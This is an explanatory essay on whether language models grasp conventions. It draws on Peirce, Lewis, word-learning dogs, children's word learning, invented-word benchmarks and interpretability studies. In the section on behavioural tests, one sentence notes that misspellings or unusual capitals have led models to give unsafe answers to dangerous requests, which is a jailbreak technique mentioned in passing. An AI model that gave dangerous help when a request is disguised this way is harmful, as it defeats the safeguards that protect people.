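# Whether language models that follow our conventions understand what they say

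## What a convention is and how a language model learns one

Large language models, the computer programs behind ChatGPT and other chatbots, learn from very large amounts of text and then produce text of their own. They can use a word that appeared nowhere in the text they learned from. Suppose someone types that to "drell" a letter is to write it and then not send it, and asks for a sentence with the word in it. A model can answer with something like "She drelled three letters to her landlord before she finally phoned him." The past tense is correct, though the definition gave only the infinitive, and the phone call makes sense if the letters were never sent. Santoro, Lampinen and colleagues noted in *Symbolic Behaviour in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that large models already conjugated and used a new verb correctly once they had a definition.

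It is hard to tell whether the model has understood what "drell" means or only continued a pattern. The word means only what its definition made it mean, and a person learning it would have had the same sentence to go on. But engineers train a model to continue text in a way that fits what came before, so we would expect a fitting sentence whether or not the model understood the word. To get further, it helps to know what a word's meaning is and what training does to a model.

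### Signs that depend on their users

Aristotle held that sounds become names by convention, not by nature. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce made this idea part of a general theory of signs. His 1894 essay *What Is a Sign?* divides signs by what connects them to the things they stand for. An icon works by likeness, as when a portrait stands for a woman because it looks like her. An index works by physical connection, as when a weathercock shows the direction of the wind because the wind turns it. A symbol relies on neither. The word "bird" does not look or sound like a bird and has no physical connection to birds. It stands for them only because English speakers use it that way.

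Real signs often mix these kinds. A photograph looks like its subject because light from the subject physically produced the likeness, so Peirce counted photographs as indices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce's Theory of Signs*, he later suspected that icons and indices always have something conventional about them. Most words are still fairly clear examples of symbols, and "drell" is about as clear an example as one could make.

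Peirce's definition also requires a mind. He wrote that an idea in the mind that uses a symbol connects it to the thing it stands for, and that without this idea there would be no connection. In *Three trichotomies of Signs*, Peirce (1902) wrote that a symbol refers to its object through a law, usually an association of ideas, which causes people to interpret the symbol as referring to that object. Neither version specifies whose mind must interpret the symbol. A printed page carries symbols even though it has no mind, because its readers interpret them. If the same is true of a model's output, the fact that the output consists of symbols is no evidence about the model.

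### What makes a regularity a convention

Language as a whole can't have begun with an agreement about what sounds stand for, because people need a language to make an agreement. Bertrand Russell made fun of the idea of "a parliament of hitherto speechless elders" who meet and agree to call a cow a cow. W. V. Quine went further and argued that talk of convention does nothing to explain language. The standard reply, David Lewis's *Convention* (1969), began as a dissertation that Quine supervised. Lewis accepted as a platitude that "Words might be used to mean almost anything", and tried to show how people can have a convention that nobody ever agreed on.

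His account starts from situations in which people need to fit their actions together and have more than one way of doing it. One of his examples is a phone call. Ana has rung Ben, and after three minutes the line goes dead. Both want to go on talking. They will do so only if one of them calls back while the other waits, and neither much minds who does which. If 1 stands for getting the conversation back and 0 for losing it, the possibilities look like this, with Ana's result first in each cell:

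| | Ben calls back | Ben waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana calls back** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Ana waits** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Two of the four cells are equilibria, meaning that neither person could do better by changing only their own choice. The numbers give no reason to prefer either equilibrium. Ana's best choice depends on what she expects Ben to do, and the same is true for Ben.

Now suppose that where they live, the person who placed the original call always calls back. Lewis counts such a regularity as a convention if the following hold, with allowance for exceptions:

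1. Almost everyone conforms to it. When a line goes dead, the original caller rings again and the other person waits.
2. Almost everyone expects the others to conform. Ana rings because she expects Ben to keep his line free.
3. Almost everyone has roughly the same preferences among the possible outcomes. Ana and Ben both rank talking above not talking.
4. Almost everyone prefers that any further person conform too, on condition that almost everyone does. Given that Ana is ringing, Ben wants to wait, and Ana wants him to wait as well.
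5. Some alternative regularity was available, one that people could not follow at the same time, and they would have had the same conditional preference for it. If custom had the person who received the call ring back, Ana would be content to wait.
6. All of this is common knowledge. Ana has reason to believe it, she has reason to believe that Ben has reason to believe it, and so on upwards.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Lewis* explains that Lewis's last condition requires people only to have these reasons, not to work through the series in their heads.

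The conditional preference distinguishes conventions from other regularities. Everyone sleeps, but nobody sleeps because the neighbours do, so sleeping is not a convention. The requirement that an alternative be available explains why words seem arbitrary. French speakers, for example, use "oiseau" where English speakers use "bird". A convention can also survive a mild conflict of interest. In the version of the phone call in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), whoever calls back has to pay, so the caller gets 1 and the one who waits gets 2. Each would rather the other called, but both arrangements are stable because paying for a call is still better than not talking. Lewis later dropped the requirement that people have similar preferences and asked only that each person have a reason to conform when the others do. He also extended the definition to regularities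 of belief, which he needed for his account of what it means for a population to use a language.

Critics have disputed nearly every part of Lewis's definition, and two of their objections matter for machines. Tyler Burge imagined an isolated society whose members believe, on religious grounds, that theirs is the only possible language. Their words are surely conventional, even though they know of no alternative. For Burge, the language is arbitrary because history could have gone otherwise and they could have learned another language with similar effort, whether or not anyone realizes this. If he is right, using a convention takes less self-knowledge than Lewis supposed, and we cannot rule out a model as a user of conventions merely because it lacks a theory of its own words.

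Margaret Gilbert, by contrast, objects that Lewis left out the "ought": someone who breaks a convention has done something wrong by the standard of that convention, as well as something unusual. Lewis had already argued that people who expect and want conformity will tend to reproach those who depart from it, so conventions tend to become norms. Gilbert answers that a tendency is not enough, because we can imagine the regularity without the norm. On her view, being bound by a word's convention would take more than matching the word's usual pattern of use.

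Only the first of Lewis's conditions concerns outward behaviour alone. The others also involve expectations, preferences or reasons, and a page of well-formed English does not show whether its source has any of them.

### How a model comes to conform

What a model learns from is the page. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe the basic procedure, which goes by the name of next-token prediction. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Given a stretch of text, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one:

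P(token*ᵢ* | token₁, token₂, …, token*ᵢ*₋₁)

Given the text "The line went dead, so she called him", a trained model might give "back" a probability of 0.82 as the next word, "again" 0.11 and "later" 0.03, with the remaining 0.04 spread over everything else. Early in training, the same model might have given "back" only 0.02. (These figures are made up.) The training text continued with "back", and the training program measures the model's error, usually as the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right token, which is about 3.9 for 0.02 and about 0.2 for 0.82. After each batch of examples, the program reduces the error by slightly adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. The program repeats this over a body of text that often contains trillions of words. To write, the finished model adds a likely token to the text, takes the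 longer text as its new input, and repeats.

Training a model to predict text should instil conventions. People write "called him back" because they expect their readers to take it in the usual way, so the convention leaves a regularity in the text, and a model that misses the regularity predicts badly. Writers keep to the regularity because of what they expect of one another, whereas the model keeps to it because an optimisation procedure has reduced its errors on their text. We can't tell from the procedure alone whether expectations of some kind also arise inside the model.

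This stage, called pretraining, produces a program that continues text well but follows instructions badly. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions, because some texts do. Developers therefore add post-training. They train the model further on selected examples of prompts and good responses, then use people's rankings of its answers or other forms of reward to make it more likely to give answers that are, for instance, helpful and honest. This is why a chatbot given the definition of "drell" responds with a sentence instead of the next entry in an imaginary dictionary.

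Neither stage included the word "drell", and no weights change when the user types the definition. Using definitions or examples in the prompt to do something new is called in-context learning, or "few-shot" learning when the prompt contains a few examples. Santoro and colleagues described models that could handle translation and programming problems passably from a task description or a handful of examples, without explicit training on those tasks. Attention makes this possible. The model represents each token as a list of numbers and repeatedly updates that list using information from other tokens in the text, so the list for "it" in "The student chose the class because it was easy" comes to carry information about the class. In the same way, a definition at the start of a conversation can affect how the model handles "drell" later on. That effect is gone in a new conversation without the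 definition, whereas training on the usual meaning of "bird" has changed the model's weights.

Image generators learn from pictures paired with captions, so the conventions they learn connect words with how things look as well as with other words.

A language model trained to predict text about sums might get better at it by learning to do sums. Many people nevertheless conclude that a language model only predicts tokens and so cannot understand anything, an inference Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. The main mistake is to treat the training target as a full account of what the trained model does. The inference also leaves out post-training, which optimises the model for something other than predicting the next token of found text.

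A model that could have learned a convention from its training text may not have done so. Models memorise some of that text, and they sometimes fail when someone rewords a task they had seemed to master, which suggests that they relied on the familiar wording. Invented words help test for this because a model cannot have memorised sentences containing them. But they don't fully rule out reliance on patterns, because textbooks and dictionaries are full of definitions followed by uses of the defined word. A model could have learned from these how a word's use relates to its definition, and a sceptic can call that a pattern too, though a very general one.

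### Meaning, reference and understanding

People who argue about whether a model understands are often arguing about several things at once. They may disagree about whether its output has a meaning, whether its words refer to things in the world, or whether the model itself understands them. The answers can differ. When a display at a railway station reads "The 9.15 to York is late", the sentence has a meaning and refers to a particular train, but nobody thinks the display understands it.

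A speaker can also say something meaningful but fail to refer. In an example from Peirce, a man on a country road learns that the owner of a house on a distant hill is the richest man in the area. If he then tells people in a faraway village that "the owner of a house" is the richest man in that area, they will understand every word, but he won't have referred to anyone unless he also explains how to find the house.

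So a philosopher can consistently grant that a model's sentences are meaningful and deny that the model understands them. Emma Borg takes roughly this position in 2025 work that Millière and Buckner discuss. On Borg's view, the outputs have the standard meanings of their words through deference to the linguistic community, so the words mean whatever they mean to the people they came from. But Borg thinks that models lack "original intentionality", a capacity for thoughts that are about things without borrowing their content from someone else, and that conscious understanding requires it. Other philosophers deny that the sentences are meaningful at all, because they think words mean something only if a speaker intends something by them.

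Different evidence is relevant to each of these disputes. If a word gets its meaning from its history among speakers, we have to find out where the model got the word, and testing the model's abilities won't settle what the word means. The history of "drell" is a one-line definition, and the only person to defer to is the one who typed it. That may well be enough to give the sentence about the landlord a meaning. But the sentence is weak evidence that the model understands the word, because a system that had only learned how definitions and later uses go together in text could have written it too.

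## What it means to be receptive to convention

Santoro and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind proposed judging whether a system uses symbols by what it does, not by how it works inside. Following Peirce, they hold that a symbol is linked to what it stands for by convention. They also stress that the same thing can be a symbol for one interpreter but not for another. Suppose Bob agrees on a code with Alice but not with Sally, and sends Alice a message as electrical pulses. The pulses are symbols for Alice. If Sally taps the wire, she can measure their voltage and timing, but they are only pulses to her unless she works out the code. So we need to know whether words are symbols for the model that produces them, as well as for the people who read them.

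On their definition, something is a symbol only for those who demonstrably understand both what it conventionally means and that it means this because of convention. The word "demonstrably" makes behaviour the evidence. Someone who takes a thing to be a symbol will behave in certain ways, and we can look for the same behaviour in a machine. Santoro and colleagues describe six traits:

- Receptive behaviour means following existing conventions and taking up new ones. Someone who learns what "drell" means can use it, and assumes that other people who use it have the same meaning in mind.
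- Constructive behaviour means making new conventions when they would be useful. Biologists made much of their later work easier to think about by introducing the word "gene".
- Embedded behaviour takes account of a symbol's relations to other symbols. A student who thinks a vector is just a list of numbers, and doesn't know the rules for combining vectors, has missed most of what the word means.
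- Malleable behaviour means changing what an established symbol means, or accepting such a change. An American in Britain soon learns to use "boot" for part of a car. Mathematicians extended "number" to cover complex numbers, and physicists could then use them to describe particles as waves.
- Separable behaviour keeps a symbol's meanings apart. A programmer who talks about Python all day still knows what a vet means by a python.
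- Meaningful behaviour lets the meaning of symbols guide reasoning. A mathematician doesn't search for a proof by trying every permitted manipulation, because an idea of why the theorem might be true suggests which steps to try.

All of these come in degrees. A small child may follow simple words and phrases but not harder ones. The Pirahã people of the Amazon have no words for exact numbers, so we might not expect them to coin a word for "precisely five trees". But they have a language, so they clearly use symbols.

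In 2021 Santoro and colleagues thought receptiveness was arguably the trait AI research had explored most. Some researchers judged language models by whether their text made sense to people, others had models turn descriptions into pictures, and some networks could learn a new word from one exposure. Santoro and colleagues saw little evidence of constructiveness, and they weren't sure that any system was malleable in the way humans are, since a model that changed its use of a word after further training did so only because researchers had given it new data.

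They also thought that receptiveness, though necessary, could not show by itself that a system treats something as a symbol. A dog can learn to sit when its owner says "dax", and an ape can learn to make a hand movement that gets it a treat. In their view, both have only associated a signal with a result. A person who makes the same hand movement knows that others could use it too, and could agree with them to change it to mean "the sweet treat, not the salty one".

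### Dogs that fetch toys by name

In 2004 Kaminski and colleagues described Rico, a border collie that knew the names of more than 200 items. *Habits as learning enhancers* gives the results of two tests. When asked for a familiar item in another room, Rico brought the right one in 37 of 40 trials. The researchers then put an unfamiliar item among seven familiar ones, asked for one or two that Rico knew, and finally asked for the new one by a name he had never heard. He brought it in 7 of 10 sessions. Psychologists call this learning by exclusion, because Rico could have ruled out the items whose names he already knew.

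The psychologist Paul Bloom doubted that Rico's words referred to anything. Perhaps Rico took "sock" only as a command to fetch the sock. A child who knows the word can also use it to point out a sock or to say that one is missing.

Pilley and Reid (2010), in *Border collie comprehends object names as verbal referents*, addressed Bloom's objection by training their own border collie, Chaser, for four to five hours a day over three years. They taught her the names of 1,022 toys. A dog may respond to a trainer's glance or posture instead of the word, so every month they also tested her with the trainer and the toys in separate rooms. Across 145 of these tests, with 20 toys each, Chaser never got fewer than 18 right.

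Pilley and Reid tested whether Chaser understood a toy's name as more than part of a command by combining three commands (take, paw and nose) with three toys (Lips, ABC and Lamb). Chaser had never received any of these commands with any of these toys. The experimenter gave 14 instructions in random order from behind a cloth barrier. Three raters watched the video, first without sound so that they couldn't know the instructions, and agreed that Chaser had done the right thing to the right toy every time. With nine possible combinations, the probability of getting all 14 right by guessing is (1/9)¹⁴, or about 4 in 100 trillion.

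This is a good answer to Bloom's worry about fetch-the-sock, but it doesn't rule out association. Suppose a robot has two lookup tables, one pairing names with pictures of toys and the other pairing commands with movements. It looks up each word separately, so it would also score 14 out of 14, and someone could teach it a new word just by adding an entry. It could even pass the exclusion test with one extra rule: if a name isn't in the table, fetch the toy that isn't in it either.

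Chaser's exclusion tests suggest that choosing the right toy is different from learning its name. She chose the new toy in all eight tests, though she needed encouragement in the first two. Ten minutes later she could still pick out five of the eight by name, and a day later only one. Pilley and Reid cite work in which toddlers also needed further practice to remember names they had worked out by exclusion. *Rapid learning of object names in dogs* (2021) argues that the tests of both collies lacked necessary controls, and that dogs probably don't learn names quickly by exclusion. Some dogs do learn names quickly under the right social conditions. In *Dogs with a vocabulary of object labels retain them*, Dror, Miklósi and Fugazza (2024) tested five dogs two years after they had learned the names of 12 toys, and the dogs still remembered between three and nine of them.

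More recent experiments are harder to explain with a simple table. In 2025 Claudia Fugazza's team at Eötvös Loránd University in Budapest worked with dogs that knew the words "pull", for toys they tugged, and "throw", for toys they fetched. The team then let the dogs play with new toys of various designs for a week, without naming any of them. Ten dogs started the experiment and seven finished, according to the American Kennel Club. When asked for a pull or a throw, the seven chose correctly about two thirds of the time, compared with 12.5% expected by chance, Scientific American reported. A table listing the toys called "pull" would have no entry for the new ones. The dogs seem to have connected the word with what they could do with a toy.

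Dror, Miklósi and colleagues (2026), in *Dogs with a large vocabulary of object labels learn new labels*, showed that such dogs can also learn names from conversations between people. *How dogs learn by overhearing*, published by Vetmeduni, the veterinary university in Vienna where Dror works, describes the design. Ten dogs heard the name of each new toy for a total of eight minutes, split into short sessions. For some toys the owner spoke to the dog, and for others the owner talked about the toy to someone else with the dog nearby. Seven of the ten learned the names both ways. In a second experiment the owner showed the dog a toy, then named it only after hiding it in a bucket. Most of the dogs still learned the name. Dror told Michigan Public (2026) that the dogs were using social cues to work out what their owners were talking about.

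These dogs are rare, and most dogs don't learn the names of objects at all. *Toy exploration in gifted word learner dogs and typical dogs* (2026) uses "word" only to mean a verbal label for an object. Dror and colleagues compare the gifted dogs' social skills with those of children aged 18 months, before children show much sign of treating words as conventions.

### What children expect of other speakers

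Children can form an idea of what a word means after hearing it once or a few times, an ability that psychologists call fast mapping. In an experiment by Carey and Bartlett, children of three and four saw a red tray and a green one, and an adult asked for "the chromium one, not the red one", or words to that effect. The children fetched the green tray, though they had never heard "chromium" used for a colour. *Fast mapping in hominids* (2025) describes this kind of guess as a first step. Some researchers test children again weeks later, because a child may work out what a word means and then forget it.

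Much younger children already pay attention to what a speaker is talking about. Baldwin showed infants two containers. The experimenter looked into one, said "It's a modi", and then gave the infant the toy from the other. The infant got the toy she had looked at only after ten more seconds. Infants still took the modi to be the toy she had been looking at when she said the word. If they simply linked a word with whatever they saw next, they should have chosen the toy they were given first.

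Baldwin's infants were working out what a word referred to. At about three, according to the research that Santoro and colleagues review, children also begin to show that they know something about who shares a word. They assume that speakers of their own language will know it and speakers of other languages won't. If the person who taught them a word later proves unreliable, they may reinterpret the word or ignore what they were told. A child who does this seems to realise that "modi" has a correct usage, which a speaker can get wrong, and so isn't treating the word as a fact about the toy, like its colour.

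The dog experiments did not test for any of this. Chaser could have learned the names of all her toys while taking each name to be a feature of the toy, as fixed as its smell. To find out, we would need to test something like whether a dog expects a stranger who speaks another language to use the same names.

### Three grades of receptiveness

"Receptive to convention" can therefore describe at least three rather different abilities.

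The least demanding way to be receptive to a convention is to conform to a usage. A recorded voice in a lift that announces "doors closing" whenever the doors close always uses the words correctly. From this we can infer that the engineers who installed it understood English, but we learn nothing about whether the lift understands anything. The same would be true if the recording had a thousand phrases.

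A system that adds an association can do something new with a word. The robot does this when it gains an entry in its table, and so does Chaser when she learns the name of a new toy. How much understanding this involves depends on what the association connects the word to. The robot's entry leads to one picture, while for Fugazza's dogs "pull" led to a kind of play, including play with toys that nobody had named for them. It would be odd to deny that such a dog understands the word at all, but nothing it did required it to know that people could have used a different word.

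Finally, a system may treat a word as something that could have meant otherwise. Three-year-olds show some of this when they expect foreigners not to know their words. An adult shows it more fully by agreeing to call the salt cellar "Napoleon" while explaining a battle over dinner, then asking for the salt in the usual way afterwards. This is the best evidence of the three that someone understands what a convention is. It may be weak evidence that they understand the word itself, since I can know that physicists might have called hadrons something else without knowing what a hadron is.

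Knowing what a word picks out is different from knowing that the word is conventional. A dog may have only the first kind of understanding and a person only the second, so we have to look for each separately in a language model. A model that writes a good sentence with "drell" has done much more than add an entry to a table, because it also has to fit the word to the rest of English. But the sentence doesn't show whether the model treats the meaning as one that people could have chosen differently.

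Burge's isolated society, whose members think theirs is the only possible language, poses a problem for Santoro and colleagues' definition of a symbol. These people don't believe that their words mean what they do by convention, so it seems to follow that their words aren't symbols for them, which is hard to accept. Santoro and colleagues could reply that behaviour matters more than professed belief. Members of the society presumably give each other nicknames and understand a neighbour who uses an old word in a new way. If so, they treat words as changeable in practice, whatever their religion teaches.

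### Objections to judging by behaviour

A behavioural test may count a mimic as a symbol user. A programmer could add columns to the robot's table for each word's language, who supplied it, and how reliable that person has been. The robot could then predict that a German speaker won't know "ball", and drop words from an unreliable source. It would match the three-year-olds on both points because the programmer knew how they behave and designed it to do the same.

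Santoro and colleagues accept part of this. When they discuss whether symbol use could develop inside a single mind, they write that it is hard to design a test only a symbol user could pass, because other solutions are always possible. People surely needed symbols to build aircraft, but evolution produced flying animals without any. This is one reason Santoro and colleagues recommend studying systems as they interact with people. A conversation partner may misunderstand, shorten a phrase or start using a word differently, and a programmer can't prepare a column for every possibility.

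That makes mimicry harder for the robot, but less so for language models, which learn from text by people who coin words, argue about definitions and correct each other's usage. A model could have learned the usual ways of doing these things without the understanding behind them. Unfamiliar tests, and long exchanges in which the model has to keep track of a word's changing usage, are therefore better evidence than familiar tests.

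Nunes and Antunes (2024), in *Machines of Meaning*, argue that a system can appear to understand a language without understanding it. They also point out that if we refuse to infer understanding from a machine's behaviour, we lose our reason for inferring it from similar behaviour in other people. Both points are reasonable if we treat behaviour as evidence of understanding rather than as understanding itself.

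The other main objection is that a behavioural definition leaves out mechanism. Two systems might behave alike in every test so far but work quite differently inside, and one might think that only the right kind of process counts as using symbols. Santoro and colleagues left mechanism out on purpose. Older AI programs manipulated separate tokens by exact rules, and many researchers thought that using symbols consisted of doing this, but the tokens had meaning only for the programmers. People also don't follow such rules exactly. In one fairly simple task that required combining familiar parts in new ways, adults were right only 70–90% of the time, so a mechanism that guaranteed perfect answers would not describe them well.

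*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) strengthens this reply. Cognitive scientists used to argue that human minds must work with symbols because people combine ideas, produce new sentences and learn quickly. Neural networks now do these things too. About 67% of the sentences produced by GPT-2, an early language model, had a grammatical structure that appeared nowhere in its training data. If behaviour of this kind doesn't prove that people have symbolic machinery, we can't require such machinery before we count a model as a symbol user.

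But the same result makes it harder to infer how a system works from its behaviour, and Griffiths and colleagues think researchers should examine the system's internal workings. They recommend changing a network's internal representations to see how its answers change, as well as "species-fair" tests that put people and machines on a roughly equal footing. Small changes to a prompt can also reveal differences that don't show in ordinary use. For example, misspellings or unusual capital letters have led language models to give unsafe answers to dangerous requests, although a person would understand the altered request in the same way.

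## Learning a new word from a definition or a few examples

OpenAI's researchers tested GPT-3 on invented words in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced the language model. They defined each word and asked for a sentence using it. They wrote the first sentence themselves as an example, and GPT-3 wrote the next five. After they defined doing a "farduddle" as jumping up and down really fast, GPT-3 wrote about a little sister who "got really excited and she started doing these crazy farduddles".

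The test covered only six words, and the researchers were the only judges. They found every sentence correct or at least plausible, though they reported every answer and never retried a prompt. But some of the sentences use very little of the definition. A "Burringo" was defined as a car with very fast acceleration, and GPT-3 wrote about one that someone's father drives to work every day, which would fit any car. To "screeg" something was to swing a sword at it, and GPT-3 wrote that people "screeghed at each other" for several minutes and then went out for ice cream. The researchers thought this sentence was awkward but could describe a toy sword fight.

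Some smaller models could not do even this. *BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners* (2024) tested OPT 1.3B, an open replication of a small version of GPT-3, on the same prompts. The model repeated the definition for one word and the example sentence for another.

The GPT-3 researchers weren't sure whether a model learns a task from its prompt or recognises one from its training. They thought the use of nonsense words was especially likely to be learned from scratch. But GPT-3's training data probably included example sentences written to go with definitions, even though the nonsense words were new.

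### Pronoun puzzles with invented words

A sentence that only has to sound right is hard to score, so *WINODICT* (Eisenschlos, Cole and colleagues, 2022) used puzzles that have a correct answer. In a well-known one, city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, so "they" must be the councilmen. Changing only the word "feared" to "advocated" makes "they" refer to the demonstrators.

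Eisenschlos and colleagues replaced that word with an invented one and supplied a dictionary definition of the original. The councilmen now refuse the permit because "they plested violence", where to plest means to be scared of something or want to avoid it. In the other version, the reason is that "they sparned violence", where to sparn means to recommend or support publicly. A program generated the invented words from letter sequences that occur in English. The full test had 496 puzzles, drawn from the original Winograd collection and the larger WinoGrande.

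The models didn't have to write an answer. The researchers put each candidate in place of the pronoun and compared how probable the model found the rest of the text:

ln P(rest | "... because the city councilmen") − ln P(rest | "... because the demonstrators")

A positive difference counted as choosing the councilmen. In the main version of the test, the definition came after the sentence, as part of "the rest", because models did better that way.

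Guessing would give 50%. After seeing five solved examples, the best model, Google's PaLM 540B, got 78.6% on the Winograd puzzles and 68.5% on the WinoGrande ones with invented words, compared with 95.6% and 85.8% with the ordinary words. The largest GPT-3 model got 72.9% and 61.3% with invented words, and the smallest models were close to guessing. Ten human volunteers, who didn't have to be native speakers, averaged 91.7% and 83.3%. When the researchers left out the definition, PaLM fell to 52%, so it was getting the answers from the definition. These scores are for models from 2022, and much stronger ones have appeared since.

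### Words that appeared after training

A model also cannot have learned real words that appeared after its training data ended. In *KoAGE*, Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026) collected 4,271 recent Korean words and expressions, worked out when each first appeared, and tested them on 21 models with training cutoffs from 2021 to 2026. The table gives average accuracy in percent for words from before and after each model's cutoff. The open-weight models, which anyone can download, were fairly small.

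| Task | Proprietary, before | Proprietary, after | Open-weight, before | Open-weight, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Define the word on its own | 34.7 | 11.1 | 11.1 | 1.1 |
| Define it after one sentence using it | 51.7 | 31.2 | 31.4 | 15.3 |
| Choose the right word for a sentence | 91.1 | 83.3 | 76.5 | 59.8 |

A model can sometimes define an unfamiliar word from its parts. One of the Korean words, for instance, combines "heat wave" and "pauper". Without context, proprietary models defined 19.5% of the post-cutoff words whose meanings were easiest to infer from their parts, but only 1.9% of those whose meanings were hardest to infer.

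One sentence of context nearly tripled the proprietary models' score on new words. That score counted only exact definitions. On 53 words from after its cutoff, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 sol gave an exact definition for 42% and a partly correct one for another 28%. Another language model graded the definitions, and in 89% of a sample it agreed with a human rater on whether a definition was exact. The newest models were tested on few post-cutoff words, only 22 in the choosing task for GPT-5.6 sol, so their individual scores are rough.

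The 83.3% for choosing is much higher than the 31.2% for defining, but it is weaker evidence that a model has learned a word. With four options, guessing gets a quarter of the answers right, and a model can also eliminate the wrong options. For example, if the sentence is "She ___ three letters to her landlord, who never heard a thing" and the options are "drelled", "delivered", "microwaved" and "divorced", a reader who has never seen "drelled" can pick it because the others don't fit.

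Kim and colleagues checked for this by looking at words that the proprietary models couldn't define on their own. When given a sentence for context, the models defined 37.5% of these words exactly, or 70.5% if we count partly correct answers. They chose the right word 86.2% of the time. So a model, like a person, can often put a word in the right place without being able to say exactly what it means.

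Another task was identifying how a word was formed, for example by joining two whole words or by keeping the first syllable of each. For post-cutoff words, a correct definition raised the proprietary models' accuracy from 48.5% to 59.3%. For older words it raised accuracy only from 53.9% to 57.2%, and it turned 8.6% of the answers from right to wrong. Kim and colleagues think that models already have a fixed analysis of familiar words, which the definition doesn't change. The task is hard partly because some categories overlap, and human annotators disagree about the same cases.

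I don't take this as a sign that the models don't understand the older words. Many people use "laser" correctly without knowing that it began as an acronym. The definition also added only 0.2 points for words that a model could already define, as we'd expect if it contained nothing new to the model.

### Coining words

Kim and colleagues also tested constructiveness, the ability to make new conventions. Santoro and colleagues had seen little evidence of this ability in 2021. In one task, a model was given the parts of a real Korean word and had to build a word from them, without being able to define the original. Proprietary models produced the exact human word 37.4% of the time. Across all the models, the new word was formed the same way as the human one in 82% of the cases that Kim and colleagues compared. But the researchers had already chosen the parts, which is much of the work of coining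 a word.

In the other, more open task, four copies of a model chatted in a simulated online community about something that had no name yet. The setting was the one where a real Korean word had emerged. Nobody told the copies to invent a word. Afterwards the researchers asked each copy separately whether a name had come up, and counted it as a success if at least two gave the same name.

In plain conversation, the copies produced a shared name in only 8–24% of sessions. When the researchers gave the copies personalities and a group culture, and mentioned the usual ways of forming Korean words, the figure rose to 88–94% for the three models in that comparison. With the same additions, GPT-3.5 Turbo never produced a shared name, but GPT-5.6 sol always did.

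The mention of word formation was a strong hint, and when it covered only ways of shortening phrases, more of the new names were abbreviations. The study also used only 25 scenarios. Kim and colleagues report that the models shared a name at the end of a short interaction, but don't claim that it became a convention. Still, the recent models can coin a word and adopt one coined by another copy.

### Training a model to learn words

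Ordinary training gives a model this ability as a by-product. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning*, trained for it directly, with a method they call Minnow. They collect several sentences containing a word such as "ski" and replace the word with a placeholder throughout. The model has to predict each sentence from the ones before it. The same placeholder then stands for a different word in a new set of sentences, so the model can't do well by memorising a meaning and has to work it out from the examples each time.

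Wang and colleagues trained small models from scratch on speech addressed to children, using about as much text as a child hears in a year. They then showed the models four unfamiliar words, each with four example sentences, and asked which word belonged in a further sentence. The models got 72% right, where guessing would give 25%. Llama-3 8B, a model trained on vastly more text, got 71%. So a model doesn't need internet-scale training data to learn words from context. However, a model could use topic as a shortcut on this test, because sentences containing the same word are often about the same topic.

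A second test removed the shortcut by measuring whether a model could, for example, tell a new noun from a new verb after one example of each, in sentences on unrelated topics. Llama-3 8B scored 64%, against 50% for guessing. Wang and colleagues then gave it Minnow training, adjusting only the numbers that represent the placeholder and a separator between sentences, and it scored 83%. Since the training left the rest of the model unchanged, most of what the task required must already have been there.

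The trained model's definitions were usually close but missed details. Given a sentence about a disappointed collector inspecting an antique watch, it defined "swiz" as something not genuine. A swiz is a deception or trick, so the definition leaves out the intent to deceive. That intent isn't really clear from the sentence, though, and a person might well have made the same guess.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, taught new words to Gemma, a small Google model. They added each word to the model's vocabulary and trained only its embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word when it enters the model. The training examples paired requests for, say, "a ___ answer", with the new word in the blank, with answers of one kind, such as flattering, wrong or very short ones.

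This changes the embedding, so it isn't in-context learning, but it shows how much a single new word can change the behaviour of a model that is otherwise the same. Across seven words, the model's behaviour moved on average 92% of the way from its usual answers to those in the training examples. The model could also describe some of the words. When describing the word for wrong answers, it wrote that such responses show "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt", though no training example had described the word.

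### How a transformer keeps track of a new word

To reuse an invented word, a model has to reproduce its spelling. It probably reads "drell" as two or more tokens, perhaps "d" and "rell". A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, divides the work of attention among many "heads". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains how two kinds of head copy a sequence in a small model with two layers:

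1. When the model reads the definition, a previous-token head passes information about each token to the next position. The position of "rell" now carries the information that "d" came before it.
2. Later the model writes "d" again. An induction head looks for an earlier position that follows a "d", and finds "rell".
3. The induction head makes "rell" more probable as the next token.

This works for any string, including one that has never occurred before. Larger models are more complicated. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that small open models made worse use of earlier text when their strongest induction head was switched off. Switching off another part of the same layer, which processes each position separately, did as much damage or more. Models can also copy in other ways. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes models with a built-in copying route. These models copied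 better than ordinary ones and had far fewer induction heads.

Copying the spelling would not help a model use the word sensibly. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found other heads that copy meanings. When they disabled these "concept" heads, models got worse at translating lists of words and giving synonyms, but could still copy text exactly. When they disabled the heads that copy single tokens, Llama-2 7B could no longer copy nonsense strings, but it could still translate, and it paraphrased a sentence it was asked to repeat.

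This suggests that a model might copy the spelling of "drell" by one route and take the meaning of "write" and "send" from the definition by the other. Feucht and colleagues tested existing words, so this is only a guess about invented ones.

If someone defines two words in one conversation, the model also has to remember which definition goes with which word. A simpler case is a text that puts coffee in Box Z and a stone in Box M. Feng and Steinhardt, in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023), proposed that the model adds a kind of tag to its internal representation of each item:

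- Box Z ≈ content of "Box Z" + name tag 1
- coffee ≈ content of "coffee" + attribute tag 1
- Box M ≈ content of "Box M" + name tag 2
- stone ≈ content of "stone" + attribute tag 2

The tags are vectors, or lists of numbers. To answer what is in Box Z, the model looks for the attribute with the matching tag. Feng and Steinhardt tested this by changing the tags but not the text. When they swapped the name tags, the model treated the coffee as being in Box M. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) adds that binding depends partly on the order in which the text mentions things. A model could use the same method to keep two new words apart.

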